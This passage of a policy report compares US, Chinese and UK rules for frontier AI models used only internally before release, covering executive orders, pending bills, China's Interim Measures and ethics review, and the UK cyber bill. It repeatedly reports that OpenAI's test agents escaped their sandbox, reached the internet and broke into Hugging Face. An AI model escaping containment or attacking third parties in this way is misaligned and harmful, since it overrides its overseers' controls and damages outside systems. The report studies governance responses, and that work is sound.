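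In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule. Every quarter, a company would have told the Bureau whether it had carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP or planned one within six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. The Bureau expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies, so it would have cost small developers and universities almost nothing.

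The rule never became final. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts. If the reporting duty had still applied in 2026, OpenAI would have had to report its internal-only research model and the model's results in hacking tests, provided the training passed the threshold. But the order didn't require companies to report incidents, so officials still might not have learned of the escape of OpenAI's agents until the company told them.

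### Voluntary tests before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" access to a model before its release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order expressly disclaims any intent to create a mandatory licensing or permitting regime, including for model development.

The order focuses on hacking ability. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development would qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. LaCasse's *Unpacking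 the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

The benchmarks for measuring hacking ability are classified. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the order gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that has tested models for safety since the Biden administration.

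The administration showed companies its detailed testing framework on 4 August but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *Baffling*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers. Most public knowledge of its contents comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.

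Neither the order nor the framework appears to cover a model that a company uses only internally. The order's 30 days are counted back from a release, and a model that is never released has no such date. Developers are invited to consult officials about models under development, but they can ignore the invitation. At the August briefings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. That timing makes sense for a test meant to protect customers, since an early version may behave quite differently from the finished product, but it means the government would usually see a model after staff had been using it for some time. With GPT-4, for example, a 30-day review would have begun in the sixth month of internal use.

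One reported provision might affect internal use during the review. It would limit employees' access to the model, keep the model in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who uses it. If "employees" includes the developer's own staff, these are sensible precautions against theft and misuse, but they would be more useful at the start of internal use than in its last month.

The government's review of GPT-5.6 dealt with customers' access to the model, and nothing public suggests that it limited how OpenAI could test the model in-house. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Three days later, OpenAI's test agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Some of them ran on a version of GPT-5.6 with fewer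 safeguards than the one officials had approved.

### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework also exempts American open-weight models, as The Wall Street Journal reported on 4 August. Anyone can download these models' weights and run them on their own hardware. Axios adds that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release.

A practical reason not to restrict released weights is that no agency can recall them from everyone who has a copy. That also makes testing before release more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can change the filters or withdraw the product. With an open model, the last chance to act is before publication, and the framework exempts the model at that point too.

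The exemption also depends partly on a company's plans, because every model is closed until someone publishes its weights. A developer could say it plans to publish a model's weights, use the model internally for months, and then change its mind. Few companies would need to do this now, since the process is voluntary, but it would matter if Congress copied the exemption into a mandatory law. The administration may narrow the exemption first. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

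Critics from different political camps object to the secrecy. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argues in the same article that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The GPT-5.6 launch supports Thierer's description, because a company that delays a product until officials agree acts much as it would under a licence.

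The administration's demands have since grown. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could look at internal models if their contracts allowed it. Congress has passed no law requiring these audits or giving auditors a right of access.

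### A ban that depends on the word "deploy"

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and provide code, training data and weights on request. They could not deploy a system unless they complied.

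The bill's definition of "developer" includes anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system, whether for internal use or for someone else. "Deploy" means only to release, sell or otherwise provide access to the system outside the developer's custody.

Suppose a company trains such a system, has it write the code for its successor, and refuses to join the programme. The company is a developer, so the duty to take part applies to it. But its engineers are using the system on the company's own servers, so it hasn't deployed anything and can't have broken the ban. The threat of a ban, though powerful against a company that needs to sell the system, has no force against one that never intended to sell it.

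Kwon and Casper also point out that officials could ask for a model's weights but would first have to know which company to ask, and a purely internal system gives no outward sign that it exists. The bill is meant to address scheming and loss of human control, which are more likely in internal systems.

A small change in drafting could extend the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban to most internal use. The bill could define deployment to include such use, as New York's original 2025 text did. It would then need an exception for tests, because otherwise a developer couldn't run a model to find out whether it was safe to deploy.

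### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

By early December 2026, three broader proposals had appeared. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised.

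| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Registration before a large company develops a frontier model, with a public report at deployment | Release | Internal or external deployment |
| Research exemption | None, but access for evaluation doesn't count as deployment | None reported | None reported |
| Internal use | Covered by frameworks, confidential reports and outside assessments | No approval needed | Government tests the model first |
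| Power to act before release | Temporary emergency orders | Regulator can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block the model, and CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow |

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised version comes from Trahan alone, without her Republican co-lead, Jay Obernolte.

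Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The requirement therefore applies at training again, as it did under Biden's order, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not the training run.

The bill protects most research through size limits. To count as large, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Few universities could spend that much, so most wouldn't need a separate exemption. But because a company must meet both tests, a laboratory that raised billions and sold nothing would also escape the duties for large developers. The regulator could raise the size limits and the 10^26 FLOP threshold but not lower them. If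 better methods produced dangerous models with less computation, covering them would require a new law.

The bill goes further than California's law on internal use. A company's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, even if that use would not be extensive. Companies would send the regulator summaries of internal-use risk every three months unless the regulator agreed to another schedule. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their risk management, including for internal models, at least every six months.

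These assessors would apply a lenient standard, asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after the company's precautions. A developer that uses a model to automate AI research may expect enormous benefits, and could argue that these justify a large risk to people who have no say.

The rules on incidents are stricter. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control or unauthorised access to weights, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in late May. If that counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI might have argued that it didn't count. The exclusion for evaluations wouldn't have applied, though, because it covers only deception in tests designed to elicit deception.

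The strongest provision lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The time limits and the hearing make abuse harder, but the Secretary could use the power only after learning about the danger. For an internal model, that would probably mean hearing of it from the company, its assessor or a whistleblower.

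Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the administration's current practice. A mandatory licence would give the government more control over products than a voluntary review does, if it survived challenges on free-speech grounds. It would add little control over a model that a company never releases, because the company would not have to apply for a licence.

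Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs on companies whose "own models break out of test environments". The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal standards before internal or external deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate for something similar in September, writing that models needed more examination before both kinds of deployment.

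A test before internal deployment would come early enough to prevent much of the harm that a release test misses, but someone would still have to decide when internal deployment begins. Staff may use several snapshots of a model during training. Testing each one fully could delay work for weeks, while testing only the first would miss abilities that appeared later. Evaluators would also need rules for containing models during tests, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during one.

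The draft also directly addresses AI R&D automation. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities or how much the company puts into developing them, and could require it to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. An oversight requirement seems easier to write than a speed limit. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, so a company could meet a speed limit by one measure and far exceed it by another.

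The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under this rule, Hugging Face could have sought compensation for the break-in even though no one at OpenAI intended it.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the tests before internal deployment might not begin until July 2028. Kwon and Casper quote OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in the new one, which Democrats will control.

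### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In December 2026, the government had to respond to dangerous capability work without any of these powers. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

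The companies had told the US government about the discovery before they told the public. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they restricted access to the findings. They began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and moved up their own deadline for adopting the newer standards to the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

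On 2 December, after hearing from the companies, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

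No federal AI statute required the companies to look for this ability, report it, restrict access to it or stop. The June order's review is voluntary and comes shortly before release. California's law might have required a confidential summary if the companies had assessed the ability as a catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't treat discovering such an ability as a reportable incident.

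The three new proposals would have only partly changed this. The MONITOR Act would have required approval before the models were released, but they were unreleased. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably have required the companies to include the risk in their regular summaries. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, since the companies and the British agency saw no immediate threat. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators might have found the ability before staff put the models to work. But all three proposals mainly regulate models, and once a mathematical attack has been written down, people can use it even if the government shuts down the model that found it.

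The reported request has an advantage over a statutory order, because an agency can make such a request within hours and adapt it to a problem that no legislator foresaw. But it lacks the safeguards that the FRONTIER Act would attach to an order. The public doesn't know what reasons the NSA gave or how long it wanted the pause to last, and a company can't easily challenge a request in court. The government also can't compel a company that refuses. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate, since their systems rely on the same cryptography, but a company less exposed to the problem might refuse.

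The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing such research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure, but warns that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stop looking for weaknesses, others may find them and keep them secret, leaving defenders unsure which algorithms to replace.

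The December discoveries support Goldwasser's argument, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third presumably could too. But other developers may need some months to catch up, and networks could use that time to switch to safer algorithms. This is a good reason to delay publishing the methods, which Goldwasser's position allows, but a weaker reason to pause the research, since defenders also need to know whether the replacement algorithms have weaknesses.

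## China's rules, which begin when a service is offered to the public

China requires checks that the US government only invites developers to accept, but its checks also begin around the time a product reaches the public. The main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other central regulators in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and they took effect on 15 August.

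### Article 2 and the draft before it

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and similar bodies that "research, develop, and use" the technology but haven't provided such a service to the mainland public.

This exemption is wider than any in the EU AI Act. It doesn't require a scientific purpose or limit a model's size or abilities. It also covers use as well as research and development, so internal deployment is exempt as clearly as training is. The Chinese text therefore rules out an argument European lawyers can make, that a model counts as marketed once staff work with it. A Chinese developer that serves only foreign customers also seems to be exempt, because the rules apply only to services offered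 to the public in mainland China.

Article 22 covers services that companies provide through a programming interface, but the Measures don't define "the public", so it is less clear whether they apply to limited access. A developer that gave twenty partner companies access to an unreleased model could argue that those companies weren't the public. That argument would fail for any chatbot that a partner built on the model and let anyone use. It is also unclear whether the Measures apply to publishing a model's weights, since the publisher supplies the model and someone else uses it to generate content.

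The April 2023 draft had no such exemption. It applied to anyone who researched, developed or used generative AI products and served the mainland public, as the marked-up comparison in Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) shows. Kawashima's *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025) describes the draft as covering everything from development to the finished service. But the draft applied only to those who served the public, so a laboratory with no public product might have been outside its scope too. The final text removed this doubt by deleting research and development from the scope and adding the exemption.

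*平衡与发展*, by Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, attributes the change to regulators taking up public comments on the draft. The three lawyers think it greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models and reassured the many businesses that wanted to use generative AI to make their own work more efficient. This is their interpretation, not an official account, but other changes are consistent with it. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the final text also dropped the draft's fines and its power to terminate a service.

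These businesses had fairly harmless internal uses in mind, such as connecting a chatbot to office software. The same wording now exempts a frontier developer whose agents write the code for its next model.

### What a launch opens to inspection

Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, call these two steps the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products. They also report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because the apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

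Once a company offers a service, regulators can also examine how it trained the model. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Under Article 19, inspectors can make a provider explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. A national standard in force since November 2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has separate chapters on training data, model security and other safeguards. A developer planning a launch therefore has good reason to keep records from the start of training.

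Suppose a company in Hangzhou uses an unreleased model to generate training data for a chatbot. Once the chatbot opens to the public, inspectors can ask where the data came from and may learn that the unreleased model exists. If the company never launches anything, the Measures give them no grounds to ask.

Even a full inspection might miss the dangers of frontier models, because the Measures don't require anyone to test whether a model can hack, help build a weapon or evade human control. They cover prohibited content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights. The standard adds more detail on personal information and copyrighted works in training data, according to *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation with commentary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace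 their models so quickly.

The penalties are also designed for services. Under Article 21, regulators apply the penalties in other laws. Where those laws provide none, regulators can issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses to do so or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Suspension would be a strong threat to the provider of a popular chatbot, but a company that uses a model only internally has no service to suspend.

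### Ethics review of the research itself

China's ethics rules, unlike the Interim Measures, apply directly to research. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) created a review system for every field of science. An organisation working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Some work also needs a second review by outside experts. According to the summary in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, this includes two kinds of AI research: models capable of swaying public opinion, and systems that make decisions largely on their own and could put lives at risk.

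The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies added more detailed measures for AI in spring 2026. These cover research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They have no exemption for research, internal use or small companies.

The leader of such a project must apply to the organisation's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithm, the data, the test methods and the expected products, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and the committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It normally reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* calls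 this a quasi-administrative approval process that a project must pass before it starts, and compares it to the regulation of medicines.

On paper, a Chinese company may need approval to begin a risky project that it never intends to release. California's SB 53 requires no such approval, and the EU AI Act mostly does not regulate this stage. However, the company's own committee usually gives the approval. The measures require companies to protect the committee's independence, but its members may hesitate to stop a project on which their employer has spent heavily. The system also depends on the project leader recognising that the work creates an ethical risk.

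Outside experts become involved if the work is on a list that the ministries can update. China Electronics News gives three categories:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

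Central state-owned companies apply to the ministry responsible for them, and most other organisations apply to the local authorities. The experts have 30 days to respond, and follow-up reviews should take place at least every six months. Organisations must also register listed projects on a national platform and report on them every year, according to the Chinese text in the Institute of Physics' *清风物语* (2026). The state could therefore learn about an unreleased model long before it would through a filing under the Interim Measures.

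It's unclear how much dangerous capability work the list covers. An agent that attacks computer networks without supervision might belong in the third category, since the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. But that category seems to have been written for machines such as self-driving cars. An agent that designs its own successor doesn't clearly fit any of the three. A large chatbot model probably belongs in the second category. But its developer may be able to skip the expert review, because Article 26 waives it where filing or licensing rules already check for ethical compliance. A model that stays in-house has no filing to rely on, so the waiver should help its developer less.

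The 2026 measures don't name weapons, hacking or loss of control. They come closest to covering these risks under the heading of controllability, where the committee must check that a system can cope with open environments and extreme situations, that users can intervene in its operation, and that the developer has monitoring and emergency plans. The committee must also check for logs that let the developer trace what happened. A committee that applied these criteria strictly could have asked useful questions about OpenAI's July evaluation, such as who would act on an alert if agents got out of the sandbox.

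Committees may not be so strict in practice. Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law professor at Beihang University, found in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* that ethics review in China had often become a formality, with vague standards and an unclear scope. Zhao also called it "soft" governance, because it rests on ethical norms that aren't compulsory. The 2026 measures respond to some of this with deadlines and detailed criteria, but they contain no fines of their own and refer to other laws for penalties. Implementation is also at an early stage. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry started a pilot programme in selected provinces in May 2026 to work out how review should operate.

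### Cybersecurity and data law

Three general laws can also apply to an unreleased model. The Cybersecurity Law covers anyone who builds, runs or uses a network in China. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision but places no duties on developers. The law's older ban on breaking into other people's networks is more useful because it has no exception for experiments. It would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but only once the agents had reached someone else's systems.

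The Data Security Law may do more to prevent theft. It defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which arguably includes a model's weights, although the drafters had databases in mind. If the law does cover weights, a Chinese company must protect those of an internal model and report a breach, even if no one has been hurt. That would be stricter than California's rule on stolen weights.

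The Personal Information Protection Law applies as soon as a developer collects personal information for training. It has no general exemption for scientific research, but it allows reasonable use of information already lawfully public. The Supreme People's Court confirmed this for AI on 7 September 2026, in an opinion guiding judges in AI disputes. According to *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (Sun, 2026), training on such information within reasonable limits generally isn't an infringement unless the person has expressly refused. If the training would greatly affect someone's rights, the developer still needs consent.

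The same opinion could make developers reveal how they trained a model. If a copyright holder sues with some initial evidence and the developer denies infringement, the developer must produce evidence of where its training data came from and how the training worked. But the copyright holder needs an output that resembles the original work, and outsiders never see an internal model's outputs.

The table compares the rules in force:

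| Rule | Trigger | Who reviews or enforces | Research exemption | Penalty | Weapons, hacking or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Service to the mainland public | CAC and other regulators | Yes, including internal use | Under other laws, or suspension of the service | Not named |
| Science ethics measures (2023) | Research with ethical risks | The organisation's committee, and experts for listed work | None | Under other laws | Not named as AI risks |
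| AI ethics measures (2026) | AI research or development with ethical risks | The organisation's committee or a service centre, and experts for listed work | None | Under other laws | Controllability only |
| Cybersecurity Law | Building, running or using a network | CAC, industry ministry and police | None | Fines of up to 10 million yuan | Hacking as an act, not as a model's ability |
| Data Security Law | Handling data | Sector regulators, police and CAC | No general one | Fines of up to 10 million yuan | Not named |
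| Personal Information Protection Law | Handling personal information | CAC and other departments | No general one | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover | Not named |

More rules on training data may follow. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published a draft with twelve measures, which would encourage developers to pay for data and clarify who is responsible when data is transferred (Gao, 2026, *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*). The draft is open for comment and has no legal force. It deals mainly with access to data, so it would do little about a dangerous model trained on lawful material.

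### Plans for a general AI law

China still has no national AI statute. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on one, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an agency official, repeated the promise and announced safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

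A whole life cycle would include training and internal use, so such standards could fill much of the gap that Article 2 leaves. But Wang stated only an intention, gave no date and didn't say whether the standards would be mandatory. The 2025 standard for generative AI is a recommended one, as its code GB/T indicates, and new ones could have the same status. The exemption stays in force until lawmakers or regulators change Article 2.

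At the same press conference, Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to one of them. Wang called for countries to develop safety standards together and to cooperate on vulnerability reporting and risk warnings (Sina Finance, 2026, *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对*). The agency therefore seems to be paying attention to these incidents, though Wang proposed no rule on testing unreleased models.

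Legal scholars have offered the government several draft laws. A model law by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, first published in 2023, proposed requiring companies to get a permit to develop or supply AI products on a "negative list", so the rules for development would apply well before release. A later version would also have reduced or removed liability for people who share AI as free, open-source software.

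Zhejiang University presented the newest of these drafts, none of which is binding, on 24 September 2026. It has 99 articles, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. Those complaints are reasonable for ordinary products, but cutting early checks to address them could make dangerous development harder to supervise.

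The courts have acted on open-source work before the legislators. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinion, Sun reports, judges should consider the licence, the security measures and how much the developer disclosed when deciding whether an open-source developer took reasonable care. A publisher that openly explained a project's functions and security risks in advance may escape liability if someone else misuses it. This is sensible for a small software library, but a warning in the documentation would do little for the victims if someone misused a model with advanced hacking ability.

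### Whether the gap matters less in China

Article 2 can be read as a deliberate choice by the regulators to protect development, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Their draft mentioned research and development, and after receiving objections they published a text that explicitly exempts it. Article 3 commits them to "tolerant and cautious" regulation, and Kawashima describes the final version as a sharp turn towards innovation within three months. The regulators may also have thought they were giving up little, since few people in 2023 expected a model to cause serious harm before its release.

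The gap may matter less in China than it would elsewhere, because the state can influence a company without a specific statute. Officials can call in executives, delay a filing needed for the company's next product, or make it harder to get computing power. The state is also an investor. By October 2026, a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had invested in a number of projects, according to a Caixin headline. China had more than 6,600 AI companies, according to the same headline, which is far too many for officials to supervise informally, but only a few of them train frontier models.

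The two readings are compatible, since a government confident of its informal power can accept a generous exemption. The second reading is harder to test because such contacts are rarely public. That reading also depends on officials knowing what a laboratory is doing, and they may not think to ask about a model that no one has registered or filed. Even if they know, they may prefer speed to caution when they see AI as a contest with the United States. With a written rule, companies would at least know in advance what to report.

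### Zhang Ying's "quasi-providers"

Some Chinese lawyers are already considering how the law should treat unreleased models. Zhang Ying wrote about this in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, in an essay republished by the business site Huxiu as *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). Zhang argues that the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models still in development, reflects an outdated idea of a model as a finished, unchanging object. Developers now build frontier models by repeatedly improving earlier ones, so an unreleased model can be as capable as a mature product and do as much damage.

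Zhang also doubts that victims will hold developers to account. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and didn't pursue a claim, which Zhang considers a rational business decision for a company with its own security team and a long relationship with OpenAI. If agents escaped into the systems that run a power grid or a hospital, the people harmed might be unable to trace the attack.

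Zhang expects lawmakers to develop a category of "quasi-providers", meaning companies that train or test a model they have not released. During that work, they would have duties such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, isolating test networks with two layers of protection and reporting security incidents. If something went wrong, the law would presume that the company was at fault. Zhang argues that it makes little sense to look for one person to blame, because many engineers may each do their job correctly and still produce a dangerous result together.

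Because the company holds nearly all the evidence, a presumption of fault would help victims, but only if they know which company to sue. Zhang's proposal therefore depends heavily on the duty to report incidents.

Zhang's examples of progress come from California and Illinois. For China, the essay only advises companies to build compliance into training and testing voluntarily, as a competitive advantage. Adding quasi-providers to China's rules would require narrowing the exemption in Article 2, because the Measures define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service and exempt those who only develop or use the technology themselves.

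## The United Kingdom: research exceptions in data law and no frontier AI statute

The United Kingdom has no rules comparable to China's main AI rules, which expressly exempt unreleased models. By early December 2026 the government had introduced no bill dedicated to frontier AI, although the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

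Suppose a company in London trains a model to find security flaws and gives it only to its own engineers. The company doesn't need a research exemption, because no British AI law requires it to test the model, protect the weights or tell anyone that the model exists. Britain does have research exemptions in copyright and data protection law, but they cover the material used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

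### What the AI Security Institute can demand

The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said the institute has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026). The institute has no legal power to demand a model, a company's test results or a report on an incident.

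The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release or action when the Institute and a company disagree about safety. If the Institute thought a model too dangerous, it could warn the company and ministers, but couldn't delay the release or stop the company's staff from using the model. The committee lists ten gaps in the British framework, including weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment.

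The committee also points out that American and Chinese firms, which are outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. This limits what a British statute could achieve, though perhaps less than it seems, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Parliament could regulate what staff there do with an unreleased model. The EU AI Act similarly covers a provider's own use of a system in the Union.

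In the ministerial answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd (2026) said that general laws on data protection, competition, equality and online safety already cover AI systems. None of these laws deals with a coding agent that gains too much access to its developer's servers. If the agent broke into another company's systems, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 would be relevant, but it raises the same problem of intent as the American and EU hacking laws.

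### The cyber bill

The government is instead adding AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals mainly with essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. It tabled an AI amendment on 19 October 2026, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises the amendment, saying it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. Smith expects the bill to cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company uses the developer's model.

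If Smith is right, a model is covered when an essential service relies on it. The internal-only model that did most of the hacking in OpenAI's July incident had no customers, so it might not have been covered. Inspectors examining a company's commercial model might still learn about its unreleased ones, which is more than the Institute can insist on today.

The bill would also require regulated organisations to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours, even if the incident hasn't yet disrupted a service (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). This duty would fall on the organisations that run the services. If a developer's agents broke into a British data centre, the data centre's operator would have to report the attack, perhaps without knowing where it came from. The developer would have more useful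 information but might not have to report anything.

Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers were considering how to identify and report near misses. Such reporting could help, since OpenAI's agents had reached the internet weeks before they attacked anyone. But the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presents the changes as protection for services such as hospitals and utilities. A near miss inside a laboratory may not count unless the detailed rules include it.

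Some MPs want an emergency power as well. Under the amendment in Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an emergency would exist if ministers had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had helped to compromise a relevant network. The government could then shut down the data centre, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The definition depends on a system's use and doesn't mention release, so it could cover an unreleased model, although the power would be of little use against a model running abroad, such as in Virginia.

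The bill isn't law yet. Business Quarter reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. They hadn't decided how far to go. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how extensive its rules should be and which risks they should address.

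### Section 29A and non-commercial research

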